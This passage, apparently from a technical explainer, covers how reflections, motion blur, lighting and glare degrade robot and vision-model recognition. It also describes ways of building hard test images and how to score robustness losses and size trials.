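Astra lost the least, although it touched the mirrors most often, in 55% of attempts with one mirror and 85% with two. Liu and colleagues warn against reading the table as a ranking, because the policies had different limits on how long they could try.

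These losses overstate the effect of reflections, because an upright mirror is also an obstacle. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the tests of WALL-OSS and Awomo-0.5 with plain panels of the same shape in the same places. They report how often a policy failed only with the mirror and how often it failed only with the panel. The success rates for plain panels in the next table follow from those counts.

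| Policy and set-up | Nothing added | Plain panels | Mirrors |
|---|---|---|---|
| WALL-OSS, one | 67.5% | 25.8% | 21.7% |
| WALL-OSS, two | 67.5% | 34.2% | 15.0% |
| Awomo-0.5, one | 60.8% | 23.3% | 15.8% |
| Awomo-0.5, two | 60.8% | 39.2% | 6.7% |

One plain panel caused most of the loss seen with one mirror, and the reflections lowered scores by only about 4 more points for WALL-OSS and 8 for Awomo-0.5. With two mirrors, the reflections lowered scores by 19 and 33 points more than two plain panels did. Oddly, two plain panels lowered scores less than one. A panel could lower scores by blocking the arm or by looking unfamiliar, and these tests don't separate the two effects.

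Reflections seem to make robots aim at the wrong place. Of the attempts that failed only with mirrors, between 50% and 88% involved no contact with the mirror or the panel, so a collision can't explain those failures. The mirrored tabletop adds no obstacle, yet it cut VPP2's success on three grasping tasks from 97.8% to 4.4%. In 95.6% of attempts on the mirrored tabletop, the gripper closed and lifted with no target between its fingers, which never happened on the ordinary table. Astra's success on the same tasks didn't change, but its empty grasps rose from 13.3% to 26.7% of attempts.

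The evidence that policies mistake reflections for real objects is weaker. A robot that grasps at nothing may have misjudged the real object's position rather than reached for its reflection. Better evidence comes from comparing attempts with two mirrors to matching runs with plain panels. In pairs where the arm touched both surfaces but failed only with the mirrors, WALL-OSS spent 1.9 times as large a share of the attempt touching the mirrors as the panels. For Awomo-0.5, the share was 6.8 times as large. We would expect this if the robot kept reaching for something behind the glass. But there were only six such pairs for WALL-OSS and seven for Awomo-0.5, and the tests with one mirror showed no clear difference.

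An object that touches a mirror can also appear to merge with its reflection. Liu and colleagues placed a T-shaped block against a mirror so that the two formed a single outline, and the robot had to push the block away. When the outline resembled the Greek letter Π, VPP2 touched the mirror about 12 times per attempt and moved the block less than a hundredth of a millimetre. Astra separated the block from its reflection in all 15 attempts, across three outlines.

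Mirrors can also reveal hidden objects, but the policies made little use of this. In another test, a panel hid some cups and blocks from the main camera, which could see them only in a mirror. WALL-OSS and Awomo-0.5 never completed the task, even with a hint about the mirror. Astra touched the real cups every time but completed the task in only one of five attempts with the original instruction.

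On a real robot arm, the policy π0.5 succeeded in 77.5% of attempts without a mirror, 52.5% with an upright mirror and 27.5% on a mirrored tabletop. Another policy, FastWAM, fell from 60% without a mirror to 30% with the upright mirror and 10% on the mirrored tabletop. Each policy stacked blocks in 8 of 10 attempts on the ordinary table and in none on the mirrored one.

### Motion blur and exposure time

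A pixel adds up all the light that reaches it while the shutter is open, so if the camera turns during that time, each point in the scene spreads over several pixels. If a robot turns at 60 degrees per second and each exposure lasts 1/30 of a second, the example camera turns 2 degrees during the exposure. A point at the centre of the image then smears over about 19 pixels (554 × tan(2°)). Near the left and right edges, it smears over about 25 pixels, because a flat image stretches the view there.

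At one metre the mug is 44 pixels wide, so it is still visible as a streaky blob. A 2 cm gap inside its handle would span only 11 pixels, and the smear would fill it in. The rim and base stay fairly sharp because they run roughly parallel to the movement. At four metres the smear is wider than the whole mug.

Unlike turning, driving past the mug smears it by the same fraction of its width at any distance. A robot moving sideways at half a metre per second covers 1.7 cm during the same exposure. This smears the mug by about a fifth of its width, which is 9 pixels at one metre and 2 pixels at four metres. Turning on the spot, an obvious way to search a room, is therefore especially bad for recognising distant objects.

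A shorter exposure reduces the blur but collects fewer photons. The table assumes that a pixel collects 1,600 photons in 1/30 of a second and that photon noise is the only noise.

| Exposure | Smear at the centre | Photons | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/30 s | 19 px | 1,600 | 40 |
| 1/120 s | 5 px | 400 | 20 |
| 1/480 s | 1 px | 100 | 10 |

Shortening the exposure to cut the blur to a quarter halves the signal-to-noise ratio. In a kitchen 100 times as bright, the shortest exposure would still give a ratio of 100, so blur is mainly a problem in dim light. A wider aperture (lens opening) lets in more light but keeps less of the scene in focus. The robot can also turn more slowly or, better still, stop before taking the picture. If it turns at 15 degrees per second instead of 60, the smear at 1/30 of a second is 5 pixels and the camera still collects all 1,600 photons.

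### Tests with real lamps and camera settings

For *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024), Baek and colleagues built a studio where they could control the lamps and the camera settings separately. They displayed ImageNet pictures on a large screen and photographed them to create ImageNet-ES, a dataset of 202,000 images.

*Measurement Plasticity* (2025) lists three ISO settings (250, 2,000 and 16,000), three exposure times (1/4, 1/60 and 1/1000 of a second) and three apertures (f/5.0, f/9.0 and f/16, where a larger number means a smaller opening). The camera photographed each picture at all 27 combinations, then five more times on automatic exposure. The test images cover two lighting conditions, with the lamps on or off.

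The longest exposure collects 250 times as much light as the shortest, and the widest aperture lets in about 10 times as much as the narrowest, so the light reaching the sensor varies by a factor of about 2,500 before the camera amplifies the signal. Some of the images must be nearly black or nearly white. A model's average score over all 27 combinations is therefore a poor estimate of how much performance a robot with working automatic exposure would lose, and the automatic shots give a better one.

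A screen also produces its own light, so turning off the lamps hardly darkens the picture on it. The successor dataset, ImageNet-ES Diverse, uses printed pictures and six lighting conditions instead of two. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025) introduced this dataset and also tested Lens, a method that chooses camera settings to suit the recognition model.

Both datasets leave out some difficulties that robots face. A flat picture of a glass mug doesn't bend the light from objects behind it, and nothing in the picture moves, so an exposure of 1/4 of a second adds light without motion blur. With the example camera turning at 60 degrees per second, that exposure would smear the centre of the image over about 150 pixels, so a setting that works well in the studio may be useless on a moving robot.

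### Glare, fog and dust on the road

In October 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, began investigating Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD). Four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust prompted the investigation, and one killed a pedestrian. FSD steers and brakes while the driver supervises, and it relies only on cameras. When Tesla began to drop radar in 2021, it added software meant to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver.

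NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports the findings of the investigation's first phase, which ended on 18 March 2026. By then the investigation covered nine crashes. In the crashes it had reviewed, NHTSA found that the software either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no warning until just before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, in each of which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

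FSD therefore seems to have missed the vehicle ahead and failed to detect that its camera images were poor. The second failure may matter more, since a driver who is warned in time can take over.

Tesla began work on an update to the warning software in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. Tesla concluded that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. It has also said that a technique it calls "direct photon-counting" eliminates the harm glare does to its cameras. Using raw sensor values could preserve detail that ordinary image processing discards, but it can't recover detail from a saturated pixel.

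In March 2026, NHTSA moved to an engineering analysis, a more detailed phase that can lead to a recall. The analysis covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles, and NHTSA is also examining six more recent incidents. We can't tell from nine crashes how often FSD fails in glare or fog, because nobody has published how far the cars drove in those conditions. NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting.

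NHTSA asked for more detail in July in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The letter excludes conditions that the car can overcome by itself, such as rain that the wipers remove, darkness that the headlights light up or bright light that a change of exposure can handle. The agency asked how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. Those distances would be more useful than the crash count for measuring how quickly recognition worsens as visibility falls.

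The letter also asks what Tesla did to reduce false braking, and whether those changes made the system miss more real hazards. Truck drivers have also complained that shadows from overpasses falsely set off their automatic emergency brakes, according to an article on NHTSA's braking rules in the trucking magazine Land Line. But the drivers couldn't be sure of the cause, and the overpass itself may have triggered the brakes.

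Tesla's answers were due by 12 August 2026. The investigation was still under way in October, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026).

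## How are difficult test images produced?

Researchers obtain difficult test images in five main ways. They select photographs that are already hard, stage difficult scenes in front of a camera, corrupt the pixels of existing images, render new images from 3D models, or edit existing images with a generative model. These methods differ greatly in how well they suit paired tests, which need an easier and a harder image that share the same correct answer.

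| Method | What researchers control | What may change by accident | Where the correct answers come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Which pictures go in | The object, room and camera all differ between easy and hard pictures | Existing labels, or people who look at the picture |
| Staged capture | Objects, lamps and camera | Small shifts in position between takes | The people who set up the scene |
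| Corruption | The type and strength of the change to the pixels | File compression; whether anyone can still identify the object | The original picture's label |
| Rendering | Every setting of the 3D scene | Settings that the software links, such as background and light; unrealistic materials | The program that built the scene |
| Generative editing | An instruction, and sometimes a protected region | The object's identity, shape or position, and its neighbours | The original label, if people confirm that it still holds |

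### Selecting pictures that are already hard

Photographs selected from existing datasets show difficulties as they occur, often several at once. RoboStressBench combines selected, edited and newly collected pictures. For the selected ones, Wu and colleagues had six trained annotators search robot-vision datasets for pictures with one of the benchmark's 16 types of difficulty. The annotators kept the dataset's own question and answer for a picture if they still worked.

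The researchers started with a fixed list of objects and scenes for pictures from the web and from their own cameras. Two programs, GroundingDINO and SAM, found and outlined candidate objects and ranked them by confidence. Annotators then threw out the doubtful ones, labelled the difficulties and wrote questions.

This procedure may favour easier objects, because GroundingDINO is a detector and a mug it misses behind a kettle may never become a candidate. Choosing pictures because a certain model fails on them has the opposite problem, since it makes that model and similar ones look worse than they are.

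The main weakness of selection is that it rules out paired tests, because a hard picture has no easy twin.

### Staging scenes under controlled light

Staged capture can provide a matching image. For *RoboLight*, Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a frame about two metres long around a robot's worktable and hung it with curtains to keep out other light. A program sets the colour and brightness of each of the eight lamps inside.

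A person guides the robot arm through a task. The robot then replays the same movements under each lighting condition, running them in reverse between replays to put the objects back. The dataset has 2,800 episodes, 200 for each of 14 conditions. The light varies in colour when the robot stacks coloured cubes, in direction when it hangs a ring on a stand, and in brightness when it sorts silver objects.

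The replays do not match perfectly because an object may start slightly out of place or slip in the gripper. These errors grow over an episode, so people had to inspect the recordings by hand.

Pictures taken under separate lamps can be added to produce lighting that nobody photographed. Light from one lamp doesn't affect how a surface reflects light from another. If the left lamp alone sends an average of 300 photons from a patch of mug to a pixel, and the right lamp alone sends 500, both together send 800. The same is true of shadows, reflections and glass, so for whole images

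*I*₁₊₂ = *I*₁ + *I*₂

Jin and colleagues' light readings are nearly additive. At the centre of the frame, the left lamp gave 73 lux and the right lamp 76, a sum of 149, while both together gave 144. The curtains matter because they block stray daylight, which would otherwise appear in both pictures and be counted twice when they are added. The sum is also wrong wherever a pixel has saturated.

The equation requires linear pixel values, which are proportional to the light received. RoboLight stores these, but ordinary PNG and JPEG files use a curved brightness scale. Suppose a spot on the table is completely in shadow when only the left lamp is on, and reaches 60% of the sensor's maximum when only the right lamp is on. With both lamps at half strength, it should reach 30%, which a file with a power-2.2 curve stores as about 148 out of 255. The two original files store 0 and 202, which average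 to 101, so averaging ordinary files makes such shadows much too dark.

Jin and colleagues made 196,000 synthetic episodes by blending pairs of linear recordings in steps of 1%. These episodes contain no new objects, layouts or movements. Blending adds the light from two recordings, which differs from combining the lamps' colour settings. The lamps gave 172 lux on red and 72 on blue but only 95 on purple, so the purple setting is evidently not full red plus full blue.

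Jin and colleagues checked the synthetic episodes by training two policies for each of three tasks, one on blended lighting and one on real recordings of the same lighting. Each policy made 20 attempts at its task. The policies trained on blended episodes succeeded in 34 of 60 attempts, and those trained on real recordings succeeded in 40. The gap could easily be chance, but the policies trained on blended episodes did slightly worse on all three tasks.

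Light also affected where the robot reached. A policy stacked all three cubes in 14 of 20 attempts under its training light, 8 with the blue part of the light halved, 4 with all the light halved, and 2 with only the right-hand lamps dimmed by half. Most failures began when the gripper closed without securing a cube, so the policy had misjudged the cube's position, whether or not it had recognised the cube.

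### Corrupting finished pictures

Corrupting existing pictures takes much less work than staging new ones. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 types of corruption to ImageNet's validation photographs, which are set aside for checking trained models.

| Family | Corruptions | What they imitate |
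|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Dim light, the random arrival of photons, errors in stored data |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Poor focus, a frosted window, a moving camera, a camera rushing forwards |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Snowfall, ice on the lens, fog, changing daylight |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic, pixelation, JPEG | Flat or harsh light, local stretching, enlarging a small picture, file compression |

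Each corruption has five severities, which gives 75 versions of every photograph.

Gaussian noise is the simplest example, and *ConwayNet* (2026) lists the steps. A program divides every pixel value by 255, so black is 0 and full brightness is 1. It then adds a separate random number, drawn from a bell curve centred on 0, to each colour value of each pixel. It sets any result below 0 to 0 and any result above 1 to 1, then converts the values back to whole numbers from 0 to 255. The bell curve's standard deviation sets the severity. ImageNet-C's five levels are 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26 and 0.38, according to *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020).

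Suppose every pixel in a patch of a mug has a value of 200 out of 255, or 0.784 on a scale from 0 to 1. At the third severity level, adding a random draw of −0.10 lowers one pixel to 174. A draw of +0.25 would take its neighbour above 1, so that pixel is set to the maximum of 255. About one in nine pixels in the patch reaches this limit.

ImageNet-C's shot noise simulates photon noise. In *ConwayNet*'s version, the brightest possible pixel collects an average of 60 photons at the mildest level and 3 at the fifth. Even the mildest level is noisier than the 100-photon exposure in the earlier example of a turning robot. The formula also treats values on the curved brightness scale as if they were amounts of light, so the balance of noise between dark and bright areas is wrong.

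Hendrycks and Dietterich point out that they saved the ImageNet-C pictures as lightly compressed JPEG files, which accidentally added slight compression damage to every noisy picture.

A more serious problem is that each picture keeps its original label, no matter how little of the object is still visible. *SwordBench* (2026), which tests ways of adjusting a model's internal representations, leaves out the fifth severity level because it often obscures the target. *ConwayNet* instead extends the scale to nine levels. At the top level, the noise has a standard deviation of 1.2, which is more than the whole range from black to white. Accuracy at such levels means little without human results on the same pictures for comparison.

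### Using depth to make corruptions more realistic

Most of ImageNet-C's corruptions ignore how far away things are. Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, introduced 20 corruptions, most of which use the distance to each point in the scene or a full 3D model of it. Fog is the clearest example. Its formula is

*I*(x) = *R*(x)·*t*(x) + *A*·(1 − *t*(x)), with *t*(x) = exp(−*β*·*d*(x))

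*R* is the clear picture's value at pixel x, *A* is the brightness of the fog, *d* is the distance, *β* is the fog's thickness, and *t* is the share of the object's light that gets through. Suppose a white mug with a brightness of 200 stands directly in front of a cupboard with a brightness of 100, in steam with a *β* of 0.5 per metre. At one metre, 61% of the light gets through, so the difference in brightness between the mug and the cupboard falls from 100 to 61. At four metres, it falls to 14. A uniform layer of fog would reduce the contrast by the same amount at both distances.

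To simulate motion blur, a program converts an image into a 3D point cloud, moves a virtual camera through it, fills in the gaps that the movement exposes, and combines the views. Nearby objects blur more than distant ones, as they do when a robot drives past. Uniform blur is a fair approximation when a robot turns on the spot.

Full 3D models allow larger changes. Software can add a lamp that casts proper shadows, or move the camera until a plant hides part of a fridge. In one test, a segmentation model's outlines of fridges stayed about equally accurate until half the fridge was hidden, while its outlines of couches got steadily worse from the start. A single average score for "50% occlusion" would hide this difference.

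Many photographs have no recorded depth, so Kar and colleagues also tried a program that estimates it. A model's errors on images corrupted using estimated depth had a correlation of 0.79 with its errors on images corrupted using true depth, but this model predicted the slope of surfaces and did not name objects. Glass is also difficult to handle, because a pixel in the middle of a glass mug shows both the glass at one metre and the wall behind it, and no single distance is right for both.

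Kar and colleagues set the severity of each corruption that has a counterpart in ImageNet-C so that both versions left pictures equally similar to their originals, on average, as measured by the structural similarity index (SSIM). Equally similar pictures can still differ in how hard their objects are to recognize. For example, blurring a patterned tablecloth changes a picture a great deal without making a mug on the tablecloth much harder to recognize.

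### Rendering scenes with 3DB

Rendering gives researchers control over the scene before any picture exists. Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021), in *3DB*, describe free software for finding a vision model's weaknesses this way. Its user works through five steps:

1. Collect 3D models of objects, and environments to put them in.
2. Choose the controls, which are the settings to vary. Some act on the 3D scene, such as rotation or zoom, while others act on the finished picture, such as ImageNet-C's corruptions.
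3. Choose a search policy, which decides which combinations to render. The simplest is a grid that tries every one.
4. Load the vision model to be tested.
5. Run the test and look for patterns in the log, for example by object, environment or setting.

Nobody has to label the images by hand, because the program stores which object it put in each scene. It can also record which part of the object's surface each pixel shows.

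Leclerc and colleagues tested ResNet-18, a standard classifier, on 16 objects. They first rendered each object in an easy pose on a white background. ResNet-18 classified the baseball and the lemon correctly every time, but the mug only 13.4% of the time, compared with 42% for ImageNet's photographs of mugs. Something about the 3D mug was therefore hard for the classifier even in easy conditions, so its errors on the mug in difficult conditions may not all be due to those conditions.

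The background strongly affected accuracy. When the researchers placed all the objects in 20 environments at random angles and sizes, average accuracy in "gray pier" was one-fifth as high as in "factory yard". They then placed the mug in 408 environments. Accuracy was highest against skies, fields and mountains, where mugs are rare, and lowest indoors and in cities. Backgrounds with more edges tended to give lower accuracy, so plain ones may have helped by offering fewer distractions, even though a model that relies on context might be expected to do worse where mugs are rare.

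That explanation is plausible but unproven. The environments were panoramic photographs that also lit the object, so moving the mug from a kitchen to a field changed both its background and its lighting. Keeping one panorama as the light source while swapping the visible background would separate the two effects.

Custom controls can reveal failures that varying light, distance and occlusion alone would miss. The model recognized the mug less accurately when the camera could see inside it. Leclerc and colleagues noticed that the mugs in ImageNet's photographs usually contain coffee, so they wrote a control that filled the mug with water, milk, coffee or a mixture. The model's answer was the same for every liquid at only 20.7% of the viewpoints, and it was most likely to answer "coffee mug" when the mug held coffee.

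The model depended even more on surface patterns. Covering the objects with animal skins, such as zebra or crocodile, cut accuracy by 90–95% on pictures it had previously classified correctly. Zoom also affected accuracy, but its effect differed between objects and sometimes depended on the background. These are weaknesses of one old classifier, although its successes and failures matched those in real photographs of recreated scenes 85% of the time.

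### Varying one setting at a time in BEHAVIOR Vision Suite

3DB places objects in backgrounds, while *BEHAVIOR Vision Suite*, by Ge, Tang and colleagues (2024), generates furnished rooms. It has 8,841 object models and 1,000 versions of 51 scenes, including houses, offices and restaurants. Users can set the lighting, the placement of objects, and the camera's position, aperture and field of view. They can also open a drawer partway, fill a cup or fold a cloth. A physics engine keeps objects from floating or passing through one another. Each picture comes with outlines, bounding boxes, distances and facts such as "the cup is inside the cabinet".

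Ge and colleagues made video clips in which one setting changes gradually while everything else stays the same. They tested three detectors and three segmentation models, all of which accept object names in ordinary language. The table summarises the detection results.

| Setting | Clips | Effect on detecting the target |
|---|---|---|
| How far a door, drawer or laptop is open | 237 | Worse as the object opens |
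| Overall brightness | 441 | Better up to the middle of the scale, then level |
| Share of the object visible | 211 | Steep fall once less than half is visible |
| Zoom | 215 | Best at moderate zoom |
| Camera tilt | 268 | Uneven, but generally better when looking down |

The result for how far an object is open is useful because few other tests vary this. Ge and colleagues suggest that existing datasets mostly show appliances closed, so an open washing machine would be an example of unfamiliar appearance. They suggest a similar explanation for tilt, which is that people often photograph objects from above.

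The zoom result mixes two causes, because zooming in crops the object and removes its surroundings, while zooming out leaves it with too few pixels. The brightness scale runs from 0 to 1 without units, so it can't be used to work out how many lux a kitchen needs. The clips average 300 frames each, but neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the number of clips is a better measure of the amount of evidence than the number of frames.

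A separate test used videos shot by a camera moving through whole scenes. The best detector, Grounding DINO, had an average precision of 66.3 for large objects, 31.2 for medium ones and 11.9 for small ones. Average precision combines missed objects and false alarms into one score out of 100. The small and large objects were different things, so the gap can't be attributed to size alone. The detectors are also several years old.

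### Editing photographs with generative models

Editing starts from a real photograph, so it needs no 3D model of the room. In *LANCE* (2023), an early version of the method, one program captions a test picture, a language model changes a single detail of the caption, and an image generator makes a new picture to match. The change in recognition accuracy measures how much that detail matters. *Predictive Red Teaming* (2025) edits a robot's own camera images to change the light or background or add an object.

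A generator used to alter a test image may also redraw the target object. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) reduced this risk in *ImageNet-E* by protecting the object's pixels. They used a diffusion model, which makes a picture by starting from noise and removing it in small steps. At each step, their program put the original object back, with noise added to match that step, and steered the rest of the picture towards more or less detail. To change an object's size, they cut it out, filled the hole, and blended a smaller copy back in.

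More complex backgrounds lowered accuracy by 9.23 percentage points on average. This comparison isolates the effect of background better than comparing ImageNet with ObjectNet does, because ObjectNet's staged photographs differ from ImageNet's in more than pose and background. But Li, Chen and colleagues chose mainly animals and left out classes such as stoves, so their figure may not apply to mugs in kitchens.

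An edit can also invalidate the answer without altering the target. *VICO* (2026) gives the example of a question about where a street lamp is relative to a sculpture, for which the correct answer is "left of". An image generator produced a new version of the picture with several lamps and several sculpture-like objects, and the new answer was "right of". The picture looked plausible, but the question no longer had one clear answer.

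For robots, smaller changes can matter just as much. If an edit smooths away the 5 mm chip on the rim of my mug, the label "my mug" is no longer correct, although "mug" still is. If an edit shifts the mug by half its width, scoring against the old bounding box will count a correct detection as a miss.

Wu and colleagues wrote a plan for each edit, listing the original picture and its annotation, the intended difficulty, the instruction to the editor, what had to stay the same, and a rule for reusing the old label. To add clutter, for instance, they drew a red rectangle around the target and told the editor to keep its contents fixed, add objects outside it, and leave the rectangle out of the result.

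Annotators then checked that the difficulty was visible, the question still made sense and the answer was correct. They reused the original outline or box only if the target still lined up with it, and otherwise drew a new one. These checks don't ensure that an edit isolates the condition it is named after. One example of "non-rigid deformation" adds a crumpled cloth to a table and leaves the other objects unchanged, which is closer to adding a distractor than to deforming the target.

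Checkers can also be biased by the answer they expect. To reduce this bias, *DreamRealm* (2026) hides the intended answer while a model answers the question from the edited picture. The model then compares its answer with the intended one, and a person approves or rejects the picture.

Checking edited pictures may remove most of them. In *PROGRESSLM*, annotators kept only 23.5%. Those edits were meant to make a picture contradict an instruction, for example by replacing an egg with an orange, so the figure can't be used to estimate how often edits meant to preserve the correct answer fail. It does suggest that unchecked edits are unsafe to use as test data. Heavy filtering also biases the test set toward pictures the editor handles well.

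Wu and colleagues acknowledge that traces of editing may remain even after checking. One way to measure their effect would be to use the same editor to make an unimportant change to the same photographs, such as slightly altering the wall colour. If accuracy falls on these images too, part of the loss comes from the editing itself.

### Choosing which combinations to test

Two conditions can impair recognition together even when neither does so alone. In Leclerc and colleagues' tests, ResNet-18 generally recognized an orange very well at double zoom, but failed at that zoom in one well-lit mountain scene. Testing different zooms only against a plain background, and different backgrounds only at normal zoom, would have missed this failure.

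Testing every combination of conditions soon requires too many runs. Six factors at three levels each give 3⁶, or 729, settings. Changing one factor at a time, as in OpenLORIS-Object, takes only 13 but misses every combination of two difficult conditions. An orthogonal array is a compromise. It lists settings chosen so that, for any two factors, every pair of levels occurs equally often. The array below needs 18 runs. Level 1 is the easiest and level 3 the hardest.

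| Run | Viewpoint | Distance | Occlusion | Clutter | Darkness | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 7 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 8 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 9 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
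| 11 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 12 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 13 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 14 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 15 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 16 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 17 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 18 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Each level of each factor occurs six times, and in any two columns, each of the nine possible pairs of levels occurs exactly twice. A tester can therefore compare average accuracy at the three distances, for example, because each distance appears equally often with every level of each other factor.

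However, the averages can make one severe problem that needs two conditions look like two separate, moderate problems. Suppose a model fails only when the mug is both at the greatest distance and in the dimmest light, which happens in runs 3 and 15. Average accuracy is then 67% at the greatest distance and 100% at the other two distances. It is also 67% in the dimmest light and 100% at the other two light levels.

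Someone reading the individual runs might spot the pattern in a failure this clear, but they could not if there were several partial effects at once. Six factors form 15 pairs, and describing how two three-level factors interact takes four numbers, so describing all the pairs takes 60 numbers, which is more than 18 scores can determine.

The 18 runs leave a bigger gap in combinations of three conditions. Any three factors, at three levels each, have 27 combinations, so at least nine go untested. This array never combines the hardest viewpoint, the greatest distance and the heaviest occlusion, so it can't reveal a failure that occurs only when all three are present.

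Run 3 sets five factors to their hardest level, so perhaps nobody could find the mug, and a failure there would be weak evidence about the model. Swapping the level numbers within a column moves some of the hardest levels to other runs and keeps the design balanced.

Whether to use the array depends on how the pictures are made. At 20 trials per setting, testing all 729 settings takes 14,580 trials, while the array takes 360. A renderer can easily produce that many pictures for the full grid. Ge and colleagues rendered 266,240 frames for a single test. The full grid is therefore usually the better choice for anyone with a simulator. On a real robot, where someone may have to reset the table after each attempt, the array is a sensible first pass. The tester can then try all nine combinations of the two factors most suspected of causing failures, with the others at their easiest level, and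 add a few three-way combinations that the array left out.

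## How should the loss be scored, and how large is it in current models?

For RoboStressBench, Wu and colleagues edited difficult conditions into pictures and asked VLMs the same questions before and after the edits. The benchmark's best performers, three families of Qwen models, gave 30% to 38% fewer correct answers after the edits. Most changes to the pixels of finished pictures do much less harm to recent VLMs, typically lowering their scores by a few percentage points, although the worst lower them by about 30. Which of two models looks more robust can depend on how the loss is measured.

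### Four measures of the same loss

Suppose two models identify mugs in the same pictures, taken in good light and at three levels of darkness. An older model serves as a reference.

| Model | Good light | Dim | Dark | Very dark | Average of the three darker levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 80% | 70% | 60% | 70% |
| B | 60% | 56% | 50% | 44% | 50% |
| Reference | 50% | 40% | 30% | 20% | 30% |

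The absolute drop is the accuracy in good conditions minus the accuracy in bad ones, which is 20 points for A and 10 for B. The relative drop divides that difference by the accuracy in good conditions, which gives 20/90, or 22%, for A and 10/60, or 17%, for B. Model B looks more robust on both measures, although A correctly identifies more mugs at every light level.

Hendrycks and Dietterich scored ImageNet-C with the mean corruption error, which compares a model's errors with those of a reference model, AlexNet. For one type of corruption, the formula is

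CE = (*E*₁ + *E*₂ + *E*₃) / (*R*₁ + *R*₂ + *R*₃)

where *E* is the model's error rate at each severity and *R* is the reference model's. ImageNet-C has five severities instead of three. Model A's error rates in the darker pictures are 20%, 30% and 40%, and the reference model's are 60%, 70% and 80%, so A's corruption error is 90/210, or 43%. Model B's is 150/210, or 71%. Averaging over all types of corruption gives the mean corruption error. If A's corruption error for blur were 33%, its mean over darkness and blur would be 38%.

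Lower is better, so A now ranks above B. But this measure mixes robustness with general accuracy. A model that scored 60% in every light would lose no accuracy in the dark, yet its corruption error would be 120/210, or 57%, which is worse than A's. Hendrycks and Dietterich also used a relative version that first subtracts each model's error on clean pictures. It gives 100% for A and 50% for B, so B ranks above A again.

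None of these measures accounts for questions that a model can answer without the picture. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) therefore also tests each model with no picture, and divides the absolute drop by the visual gain, which is the accuracy with a clean picture minus the accuracy with none. If A and B would both get 40% right by guessing from the question alone, darkness removes 20 of the 50 points that A gained from the picture and 10 of the 20 that B gained.

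| Measure | A | B | Looks more robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute drop | 20 points | 10 points | B |
| Relative drop | 22% | 17% | B |
| Corruption error | 43% | 71% | A |
| Share of visual gain lost | 40% | 50% | A |

A is the better choice for a dim kitchen because it is right more often there. The drop is more useful for finding out what goes wrong, but it means little without the clean score.

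### How many trials a comparison needs

Chance can produce or hide a loss when a test is small. NVIDIA gives an example in an article on RoboLab, its simulated benchmark for robot policies. A policy that succeeds in 90% of 70 rollouts (complete attempts at a task) has a 95% Clopper-Pearson confidence interval of 80.5% to 95.9%. A policy whose true success rate was at the lower end would do this well or better only 2.5% of the time, and one at the upper end would do this badly or worse just as rarely. With 1,030 rollouts, the interval narrows to 88.0% to 91.8%.

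Detecting a difference between two conditions takes more trials than many robot tests include. If the true success rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of trials needed in each condition is about

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a fall from 80% to 70%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.21)/0.01, or about 290 trials per condition and 580 in all.

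Using the same scenes in both conditions can reduce this number. Some kitchens are easy in any light and others are hard in any light, and a paired test removes that variation. Only the scenes where the two results differ carry information about the loss. If *b* is the share of scenes where the robot succeeds only in good light, and *c* is the share where it succeeds only in the dark, the number of pairs needed is about

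*n* = 7.84 × [(*b* + *c*) − (*b* − *c*)²] / (*b* − *c*)²

The fall is 10 points in every row of the next table.

| Succeeds only in good light | Succeeds only in the dark | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 14% | 290 |
| 15% | 5% | 150 |
| 12% | 2% | 100 |

The first row shows the case where success in one light is independent of success in the other, so pairing gains nothing. This can happen with robots, because the same arm may succeed and then fail in an identical scene. Pairing helps more with VLMs, which can be set to give the same answer to the same picture every time.

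The difference matters on real robots because trials are slow. According to Understanding Robots, a publication on robotics, the startup Pantograph needed a day and a half to complete 160 trials with six robots. At that rate, 580 trials would take more than five days and 100 pairs just under two. Most robot benchmarks run only dozens of trials per task. With 30 trials per condition and a baseline success rate of 80%, success would have to fall to about 47% for a test to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. Astra, for example, fell from 65.0% to 62.5% with one mirror, a difference of one attempt out of 40.

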